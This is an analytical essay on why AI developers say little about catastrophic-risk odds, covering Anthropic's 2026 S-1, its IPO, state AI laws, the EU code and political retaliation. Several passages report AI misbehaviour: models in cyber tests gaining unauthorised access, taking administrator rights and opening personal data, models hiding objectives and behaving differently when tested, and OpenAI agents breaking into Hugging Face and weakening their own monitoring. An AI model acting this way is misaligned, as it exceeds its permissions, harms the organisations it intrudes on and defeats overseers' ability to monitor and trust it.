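SEC rules require companies to disclose risk factors and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. If the risk factor section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The rules do not require probabilities or dates.

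Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to mention every danger but little reason to say how likely each one is. Omitting a warning can cost a company billions, while adding one costs almost nothing if investors buy the shares anyway. A stated probability gives a plaintiff something precise to dispute. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. If Anthropic had printed Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, and a senior researcher had argued for 40 per cent in an internal memo, buyers might claim that the company should have disclosed the memo.

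Under a law Congress passed in 1995, investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings. The law does not protect forecasts made in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had an ordinary legal reason to leave odds and dates out of its S-1, the filing for its offering. That reason is weaker now that the company is listed, although a court would have to decide whether a probability of human extinction is the kind of forecast Congress meant to protect.

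### The quiet period

US law also limits what a company may say outside its prospectus while it prepares to sell shares. Before it publicly files its registration statement, it generally may not offer the shares to the public, and the SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in them. After filing, the company still has to make most written offers through the prospectus. If it breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the sale and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Lawyers call the time covered by these rules the quiet period and usually tell clients to observe it until 25 days after the offering.

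Anthropic's announcement of 1 June 2026 shows how little a company can safely say. In two paragraphs, the company stated that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. It cited the SEC rule that permits such notices and added that it was not offering to sell anything. The public could not read the draft for almost five months. A company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

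In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders while the company was preparing its IPO. Google had to reprint the whole interview in its prospectus, which made it liable for what they had said. An AI executive who is asked for the odds of catastrophe during an offering may therefore decline to answer in order to limit the company's liability, rather than to hide the danger.

However, the quiet period explains little of what AI developers have left out. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and addressed the Security Council between the confidential filing and the public one, and he published his second essay 11 days after trading began. Warning that rogue agents could take over the internet seems unlikely to help sell shares, unless such warnings are advertising, as one theory holds. Sam Altman gave no serious odds of catastrophe in the decade before OpenAI filed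 its draft, when no offering restrained him.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the length of the risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours to read.

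The filing's best-known sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full, is about extinction. In it, Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. It considered the danger greatest if people misused, copied or weaponised such systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

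In its S-1, Anthropic was more direct about how it might lose control of AI systems. It warned that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" because of misalignment, badly specified goals or a tendency to preserve themselves. Anthropic's own models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If they were misaligned, they could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had described much the same mechanism in a June essay for the general public, and Anthropic presented it to investors as a business risk.

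Anthropic also admitted that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The draft that Reuters reviewed in September gave a further reason, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

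Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the entire insurance industry, could cover. This is one of the most useful passages for a shareholder because it describes how a disaster far short of extinction could bankrupt the company.

The disclosures were plainest about past incidents. As Mills reported, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also wrote that people had already circumvented its safeguards and might do so again. After the Alphabet case, no careful lawyer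 would have let the company say only that this "could" happen. The law thus puts much more pressure on companies to be specific about accidents they have had than about a catastrophe they fear might happen.

According to press accounts of the filing, Anthropic gives several causes but no probability or date. Amodei's estimate was already public, so its absence from the S-1 can hardly have deceived an attentive investor. Anthropic's spending on safety would have been more informative. The Straits Times noted that in the draft the company described this work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as uncertain, without saying how much it cost. Earlier in September, Anthropic had said that safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Investors can compare a figure like this from year to year, which they can't do with a statement of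 concern.

### Criticisms of the filing

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI risk, thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot". He complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. In his view, it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

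His point about grammar is substantive, because "Concerns have been raised" leaves out who is concerned, how many people are, and how worried they are. Anthropic could have printed the odds that Amodei and Evan Hubinger had already given in public. Instead, the sentence commits the company only to the fact that some people worry. Even so, Anthropic volunteered that some of those people work there, and the passages on misalignment are fairly specific and in the active voice.

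Mowshowitz also read the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself. He reported that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it does not "close the loop" by having AI take over the work of building better AI. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes a harsher complaint from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who accused AI leaders of telling the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that it gives them a competitive advantage. Anthropic was not silent, since it told investors about both the advantage and the danger, but a buyer who skims a 300-page document could easily remember only the advantage.

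Bhaskar Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objected that Anthropic's S-1 filing protects the wrong people. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argued that the filing presents rogue agents, lost jobs and concentrated power as possible harms to Anthropic, not to everyone else. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, many of which the filing barely touches. For example, Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI only once and never discussed the loss of professional skills. He proposed that the company publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about what its products could do to people who own no shares.

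The obvious reply is that a prospectus is meant to inform potential investors. The SEC's rule requires companies to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares, so even a company that complied fully would write about lawsuits and lost customers. The S-1 is also free to read, and journalists reported its most alarming sentence worldwide within a day or two.

This reply doesn't rebut Chakravorti's proposal, because he wants an additional document. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't meet that demand. Delaware law requires such companies to report at least every two years on how they have served the public, but the report goes to shareholders. Most of Chakravorti's examples, such as a doctor whose skills declined, are far from catastrophic. For catastrophic risk, a public statement would be most useful if it included the company's estimate of the odds and what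 it would do to reduce them.

He also pointed to a line in the filing where Anthropic warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". This is the most direct evidence so far that a developer's lawyers have considered the legal risk of speaking candidly. It does not show that they advised silence, and Amodei kept talking about AI risk. The warning came true within weeks, when the advocacy groups that sued in November quoted the S-1's passage about insurers.

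### Why the warning was there at all

Securities law can only partly explain why Anthropic warned investors of existential risk, although DMNews gave it as the reason. The SEC requires risk factors from Alphabet and Meta too, yet Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. If extinction is a material risk for Anthropic, it is hard to see why it would not be one for Alphabet, which makes Gemini.

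The difference may lie in what the companies had said before. Anthropic's leaders had talked about catastrophe for years, so if its prospectus had omitted the subject, buyers could have quoted Amodei's essays as proof that he knew of a danger the filing left out. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai has said little about it, so a plaintiff would have much less to quote. The law is therefore more demanding for companies that have been candid, which gives a developer that expects to sell shares one day a reason never to raise the subject.

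The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would recast extinction risk as regulatory trouble, reputational damage and legal liability. The lawyers did include all three, along with a passage on political backlash, but they also used the phrase "existential risks to humanity". If the company had thought those words would ruin the offering, it would have tried harder to avoid them.

### The listing

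Investors bought the shares anyway. On 18 November Anthropic priced them at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78. It also increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81.3 billion. It was the largest IPO in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

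Trading began the next day at $111.50, but the price dropped quickly and closed at $97.17, according to *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 per cent the same day. News reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at the higher closing price, presumably because the reports counted its shares differently.

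Investors may have believed the warning completely and still preferred Anthropic to other shares, because extinction would make every share worthless. Suppose an investor has $1,000 to put into either Anthropic or a supermarket chain for ten years. If nothing goes wrong, she expects the Anthropic shares to grow to $3,000 and the supermarket shares to $1,500. If governments pause AI development, she expects the Anthropic shares to fall to $500 and the supermarket shares still to reach $1,500. The table shows what each investment is worth to her on average.

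| What she believes | Anthropic | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing will go wrong | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| There is a 10 per cent chance of extinction | $2,700 | $1,350 |
| There is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and a 70 per cent chance of a pause if people survive | $1,125 | $1,350 |

A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces the expected value of both investments by a tenth, so Anthropic remains twice as attractive as the supermarkets. A likely pause, lawsuit or strict new law would reverse the investor's choice, because it would hurt Anthropic but not the supermarkets.

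Someone who expects to die soon might spend money instead of saving it. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that widespread belief in imminent extinction should therefore raise long-term real interest rates. Those rates would be a better indicator of investors' fears than one company's share price, but they could still mislead, because people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save.

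Investors' statements and trades in 2026 fit this reasoning. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that Anthropic's valuation was "too rich for our tastes", and mentioned the size of the market and doubts about how well the company could hold off competitors. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after Amodei's September essay because investors feared a slowdown in development. One day's trading is weak evidence, since many things move share prices. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind the calls to slow down unless the companies stopped buying computing power and training models.

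The warnings may still have hurt Anthropic's fundraising. In September it was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and it ended up raising less at a lower valuation. But those talks were preliminary, technology shares had been volatile for weeks, and the company's growth had slowed over the summer, so nobody can tell from the price how much investors marked it down for the danger.

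If investors mainly fear a slowdown, a developer has little reason to hide the odds of extinction from them and more reason to be vague about what would make it stop development. Anthropic did tell investors it would slow down, but mostly on the condition that the rest of the industry did too. Mowshowitz read its S-1 as committing the company to little unilaterally beyond letting in outside evaluators. When Amodei rang Nasdaq's opening bell, he said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. The shares closed up 17 per cent that day, so either investors did not mind the promise or they did not expect it to cost much.

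### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI also gave investors a list of risks in 2026, but privately. In March, CNBC described the document, which the company had sent to prospective investors during a financing round in which it had already announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others. OpenAI warned about its dependence on Microsoft, a possible conflict over Taiwan that could cut off its chip supply, and about $665 billion in planned spending on computing power through 2030. It also disclosed three lawsuits by Elon Musk or xAI and at least 14 by ChatGPT users or their families, who blamed the product for mental illness leading to suicide and other injuries.

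CNBC mentioned no warning about loss of control, extinction or any other catastrophe. A journalist who saw such a warning would probably have reported it, but a short article can't prove that a long document doesn't contain one. Leaving it out would fit the finding by Allmendinger and colleagues that companies disclose the harms that threaten to cost them money. OpenAI was not hiding the danger from the public, since it had called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic in a public statement four months earlier.

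Securities law required less disclosure from OpenAI in March than from Anthropic in October. OpenAI sold its shares privately, which requires no registration statement, so Section 11 did not apply and no rule required a full list of risk factors. Rule 10b-5 did apply, but after *Macquarie*, investors could challenge a missing warning only if its absence made something else in the document misleading. OpenAI's agents also did not break into Hugging Face until July, so the March document could not have disclosed the break-in.

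In September Altman told Fortune that an IPO now would be "ill-advised", which Randall took to mean a listing in 2027 at the earliest. Whatever his reasons, waiting also delays when OpenAI has to publish its risk factors and accept liability for what it leaves out. OpenAI does not appear to have made its confidential June draft public since then.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Its prospectus devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risk factors, compared with about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's September draft, according to The Straits Times. This difference doesn't show that SpaceX concealed anything, because much of its business is rockets and satellites, and a warning of extinction can fit in one sentence. But SpaceX's prospectus probably contained no warning as blunt as Anthropic's, despite Musk's own warnings. Reports on Anthropic's filing, published months after SpaceX listed,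 described Anthropic's warning of existential risk as nearly or entirely unprecedented.

OpenAI's prospectus will be a better test of whether fear of investors keeps developers quiet about catastrophic risk. Before November 2026, Altman could reasonably have worried that the words "existential risks" would scare investors away. He has now seen his closest competitor use them and then complete a record IPO. If OpenAI still plays down catastrophic risk when it files, it will need a reason other than fear of investors.

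## Regulation and political retaliation

Governments could impose a slowdown, which investors seem to fear more than extinction. A developer therefore has to consider what its warnings might lead legislators and officials to do. Critics accuse AI companies both of playing down catastrophic risk to avoid regulation and of playing it up to get regulation that suits them.

### Two opposed arguments

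People who make either accusation assume that a company's warnings make new rules more likely. Those who accuse companies of keeping quiet also think the rules would hurt a developer more than help it, and that its executives therefore withhold what they believe. If they are right, companies will probably say least when a legislature is close to acting, and their private estimates of the risk will probably be more alarming than their public statements.

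Some people think AI companies speak up about catastrophic risk to shape regulation. In their view, a new law can help a developer by hurting its competitors more or by heading off a stricter law. Suppose that complying with a law costs $20 million a year. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The larger company might then frighten legislators into passing the law. If so, companies would warn loudest when they can influence a bill, and would support rules that cost them little.

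An executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe would also warn of it and ask for rules. The most informative cases are therefore those where a company's stated fears conflict with its interests.

### Altman on licensing, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the AI industry would do significant harm to the world. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits and for tests of dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.

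OpenAI was less supportive of strict rules in Europe. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European Union officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Altman could reply that GPT-3 was far less capable than the systems he wanted licensed.

On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman testified to the Senate again. Senator Ted Cruz asked how much harm it would do if the United States followed Europe and made developers get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". A licence is a form of advance approval, so he was rejecting something close to his own earlier licensing proposal. However, Cruz had described a heavy-handed process, and Altman had wanted to license only the most capable systems.

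By September 2026 he had moved back to supporting regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, reported that he and Dario Amodei both said the most powerful models need regulation and independent testing before release.

Altman's warnings and his support for regulation have risen and fallen together. This pattern would fit if he used warnings to get rules, went quiet to avoid them, or simply wanted rules when he was worried. Political convenience explains some of the changes better than others. Asking for a licensing requirement in 2023 carried little risk for him, because Congress was not close to creating one, and opposing advance approval in 2025 suited a new administration that had just revoked its predecessor's order on AI oversight. In September 2026 he asked for rules while the president was calling the danger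 a hoax, which is harder to explain by convenience, although elections that could change Congress were only weeks away. Showing that Altman kept quiet in 2025 to avoid regulation would require evidence that he was privately as worried then as in 2023.

### Lobbying on state bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, gave developers their first serious chance to support a law against catastrophic risk. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

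OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that Congress should regulate such risks, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that he was asking developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already promised to do. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. Google and Meta opposed the bill too.

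Wiener's reply supports the idea that candour invites regulation, because he turned the companies' voluntary promises into a bill. A developer that had promised nothing would have been harder to argue with. But OpenAI responded by arguing about who should make the rules, without denying the danger or refusing to discuss it.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. After he accepted several of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, called for the bill to pass. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models.

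Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead of liability. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments later removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold, according to the California Legislature. Lobbying may explain these changes, but so may the wish to avoid another veto. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked him to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 would then have required little more of a company that had signed either one.

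New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic objected that such fines could hurt smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result.

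AI companies and their executives have funded opposing sides in the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

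On this record, neither company fell silent about catastrophe when lawmakers were considering a bill. Both preferred disclosure duties to liability and large fines, which fits the view that developers speak up to shape the rules. But the claim that they want to crush start-ups fits SB 53 poorly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic endorsed a law that put a heavier burden on itself than on its smallest competitors.

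### What the companies stood to gain in September 2026

The Associated Press asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their September warnings. ABC News reported that their answers included influence before the midterm elections, public favour, and the chance to set the terms of the companies' own safety rules. Both companies also needed money from investors. According to the report, they treated Jacob Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders, although he had called for a pause in development.

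In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that the largest developers were building a "moat" and could block smaller competitors by persuading investors, chipmakers and cloud companies that they were the safest bet. This could happen without any new law, so SB 53's exemption for small companies doesn't address this concern. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) made the more familiar accusation that the companies were using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

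An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois said her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply is broadly accurate, though the company also asked for weaker versions of the bills it was discussing. OpenAI's reply is stronger evidence of sincerity because a pause costs money, but how much stronger depends on how long the pause lasted. The accusations are based on what the companies stood to gain, and the analysts produced no internal document showing that either company issued its warnings for that reason.

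By contrast, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in war. This would reverse the usual substitution, with a company talking about extinction to avoid questions about surveillance or its military customers. The developers' lobbying partly supports her criticism, because they have campaigned much harder for laws on catastrophic risk than for laws on lost jobs, data centres or the effects of chatbots on children, which American voters raise more often. Her criticism fits the hacking incidents less well, because Amodei discussed them in his September warning.

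### The president's "hoax" and Anthropic's S-1

Speaking about catastrophe can also turn politicians against a company. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Anyone who thinks the companies wanted rules purely for profit would need to answer that question, but Trump treated the calls for regulation as a sign of bad business sense.

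Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei responded that month to what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies, and wrote that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing.

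Retaliation, meaning the use of government power to punish a company for what it says, can harm the company far more than insults. In its S-1 in October, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company listed investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It did not name Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) relayed Axios's view that "the subtext is clear".

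Companies often warn investors that governments may change the rules, as The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) noted. Anthropic's warning is unusual because it ties the danger to the company's own speech. This is good evidence that Anthropic sees political punishment as a possible consequence of talking about safety. But the company also wrote that it expected to keep speaking about AI policy and backing political groups, so the risk has not silenced it.

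A developer with large federal contracts and no history of warnings could look at Anthropic's list and decide to say nothing, and outsiders would probably never know. Fear of Trump cannot explain older silences, such as Mark Zuckerberg's absence from the 2023 statement on extinction. The risk of retaliation seems to depend on a company's other political relationships too. Altman also backed a slower pace, but Trump's posts singled out Anthropic, which he said his administration had stopped "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Trump and Altman had met the previous week at a Republican convention in Dallas.

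### Export controls and the Pentagon dispute

The clearest case in which warnings may have hurt a developer came in June 2026, when Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported a Financial Times count of the words published that year by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 of OpenAI's. Critics said Anthropic had helped bring the ban on itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* also linked the warnings to the ban, saying that no company had had its warnings turned against it so brutally.

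If officials imposed the controls because they believed Anthropic's warnings, the controls were regulation, and the case supports the view that naming a danger invites regulation. If officials instead used the warnings as an excuse to punish a company they disliked, the controls were retaliation. The government's stated reason was narrower. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the White House feared people could get around the guardrails on Fable 5, and that Anthropic had brushed the concern aside. A company that had never mentioned extinction could have faced the same objection. The government later lifted the controls, and in October Anthropic warned investors that the controls might return.

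Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about whether the military could use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

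The Pentagon dispute was over the terms on which Anthropic sells its models, so it does not show a developer being punished for a claim about catastrophic risk. It may still influence what other companies say. An executive who saw the government label an American company a security risk over one disagreement might hesitate to start another. However, Semafor observed that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to recruit.

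### What SB 53 requires developers to disclose

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so large developers in California can no longer choose complete silence about catastrophic risk. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives these thresholds. An earlier version of the bill set the number of people at 100.

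The harm must also result from a model doing one of three things: helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The California Assembly noted several exclusions, including information that people could easily find elsewhere and lawful activity by the federal government. Concentration of power, one of the two outcomes that Altman said the world must avoid, falls outside the definition unless it also causes deaths or damage in one of those ways. SB 53 therefore does not require a developer to mention this risk, even if it is the one the developer fears most.

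Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish the results of their risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen writes that they may leave out trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must tell readers what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

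Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. This restriction matters because AI systems that help to build their successors do much of that work inside the company before any release. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark worried about this process in their June paper.

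Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and probably cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. OpenAI later admitted that agents had weakened their own monitoring, which comes closer to the definition.

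Employees have some protection if they speak up. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or on social media. It therefore gives the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter only part of what they asked for.

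### What the EU code sends to officials

The European Union asks developers to disclose more, but most of that information stays with officials. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

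Under that chapter, a developer must estimate, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe each major risk from its model is. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The developer sends these estimates to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules. It must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

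| Information | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Officials, sometimes with a public summary |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Public, with redactions | Officials, sometimes with a public summary |
| Serious incidents | Officials | Officials |
| Likelihood and severity of harm | Not specifically required | Officials, in numbers or words |
| When models will reach a higher level of risk | Not required | Officials |

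EU officials may already have estimates of likelihood and timing that OpenAI and Google have not given the public. These estimates would be much narrower than p(doom) because each concerns one developer's models. They may also be vague, since a company can satisfy the EU's code of practice by calling a risk "low". But it would be hard to excuse a developer that gives the AI Office a date and then tells an interviewer that nobody can put a date on the danger. The code does not stop a company from publishing what it submits, except for details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

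### Whether banning misleading statements encourages vagueness

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought this would discourage companies from discussing the subject at all. The commenter argued that saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is probably safer than saying something a court might later call misleading, especially if the company's view is unpopular.

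An executive may privately believe that her next model has a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If she publishes that figure and explains its basis, she is fairly safe, because the ban exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. If she says the model poses no danger, she breaks the law. If she says that "all powerful technologies carry risks", she probably doesn't, because the remark is too general to prove false. The ban therefore makes lying riskier but gives her little reason to choose candour over vagueness. A cautious lawyer might still prefer the vague statement, because a court could find the published estimate unreasonable.

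The penalty is also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, so a developer as large as Anthropic has much more to fear from shareholders than from SB 53. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both became more outspoken about catastrophe in 2026, the first year the ban applied. They might have been more specific without the ban, but there is no sign that it silenced them.

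The duty to publish risk assessments limits vagueness better than the ban does, because a company can't comply by declining to comment. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and thresholds. To get clearer answers, a legislature would have to require specific facts, and American courts restrict what it can require.

### Enforcement and compelled speech

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's safety framework remains the best-known accusation that a developer broke the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under consumer protection and public nuisance law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It is therefore too early to judge how well any of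 these laws works.

The US Constitution also limits what a state can make companies say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social media company challenged a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to state opinions on contested political subjects. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those requirements. Courts more readily uphold laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell.

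A requirement to publish a probability of human extinction could also be challenged as compelled speech. Any such estimate is a disputed opinion, and the president has called the idea a hoax. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who doubts that AGI is a meaningful goal, could object that the state was forcing him to discuss a danger he considers imaginary. Requirements to disclose past incidents or test results look much safer, and so does a duty to register safety tests before running them, as drug companies do with clinical trials. A legislature could also ask whether a company's board used an estimate of catastrophic risk when it approved a model. That is a question of fact, although the company might argue that revealing the number would be compelled opinion.

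No major developer has yet persuaded a court to strike down SB 53. A company that brought such a case would have to argue publicly for its right not to discuss catastrophic risk, and the bad publicity may deter it. In December 2025 xAI challenged another California law, partly on free speech grounds. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### Embedded evaluators

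Outside evaluators can tell the public what a developer leaves out only if they are free to publish what they find. SB 53 no longer requires audits, but Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily gave evaluators access in late 2026.

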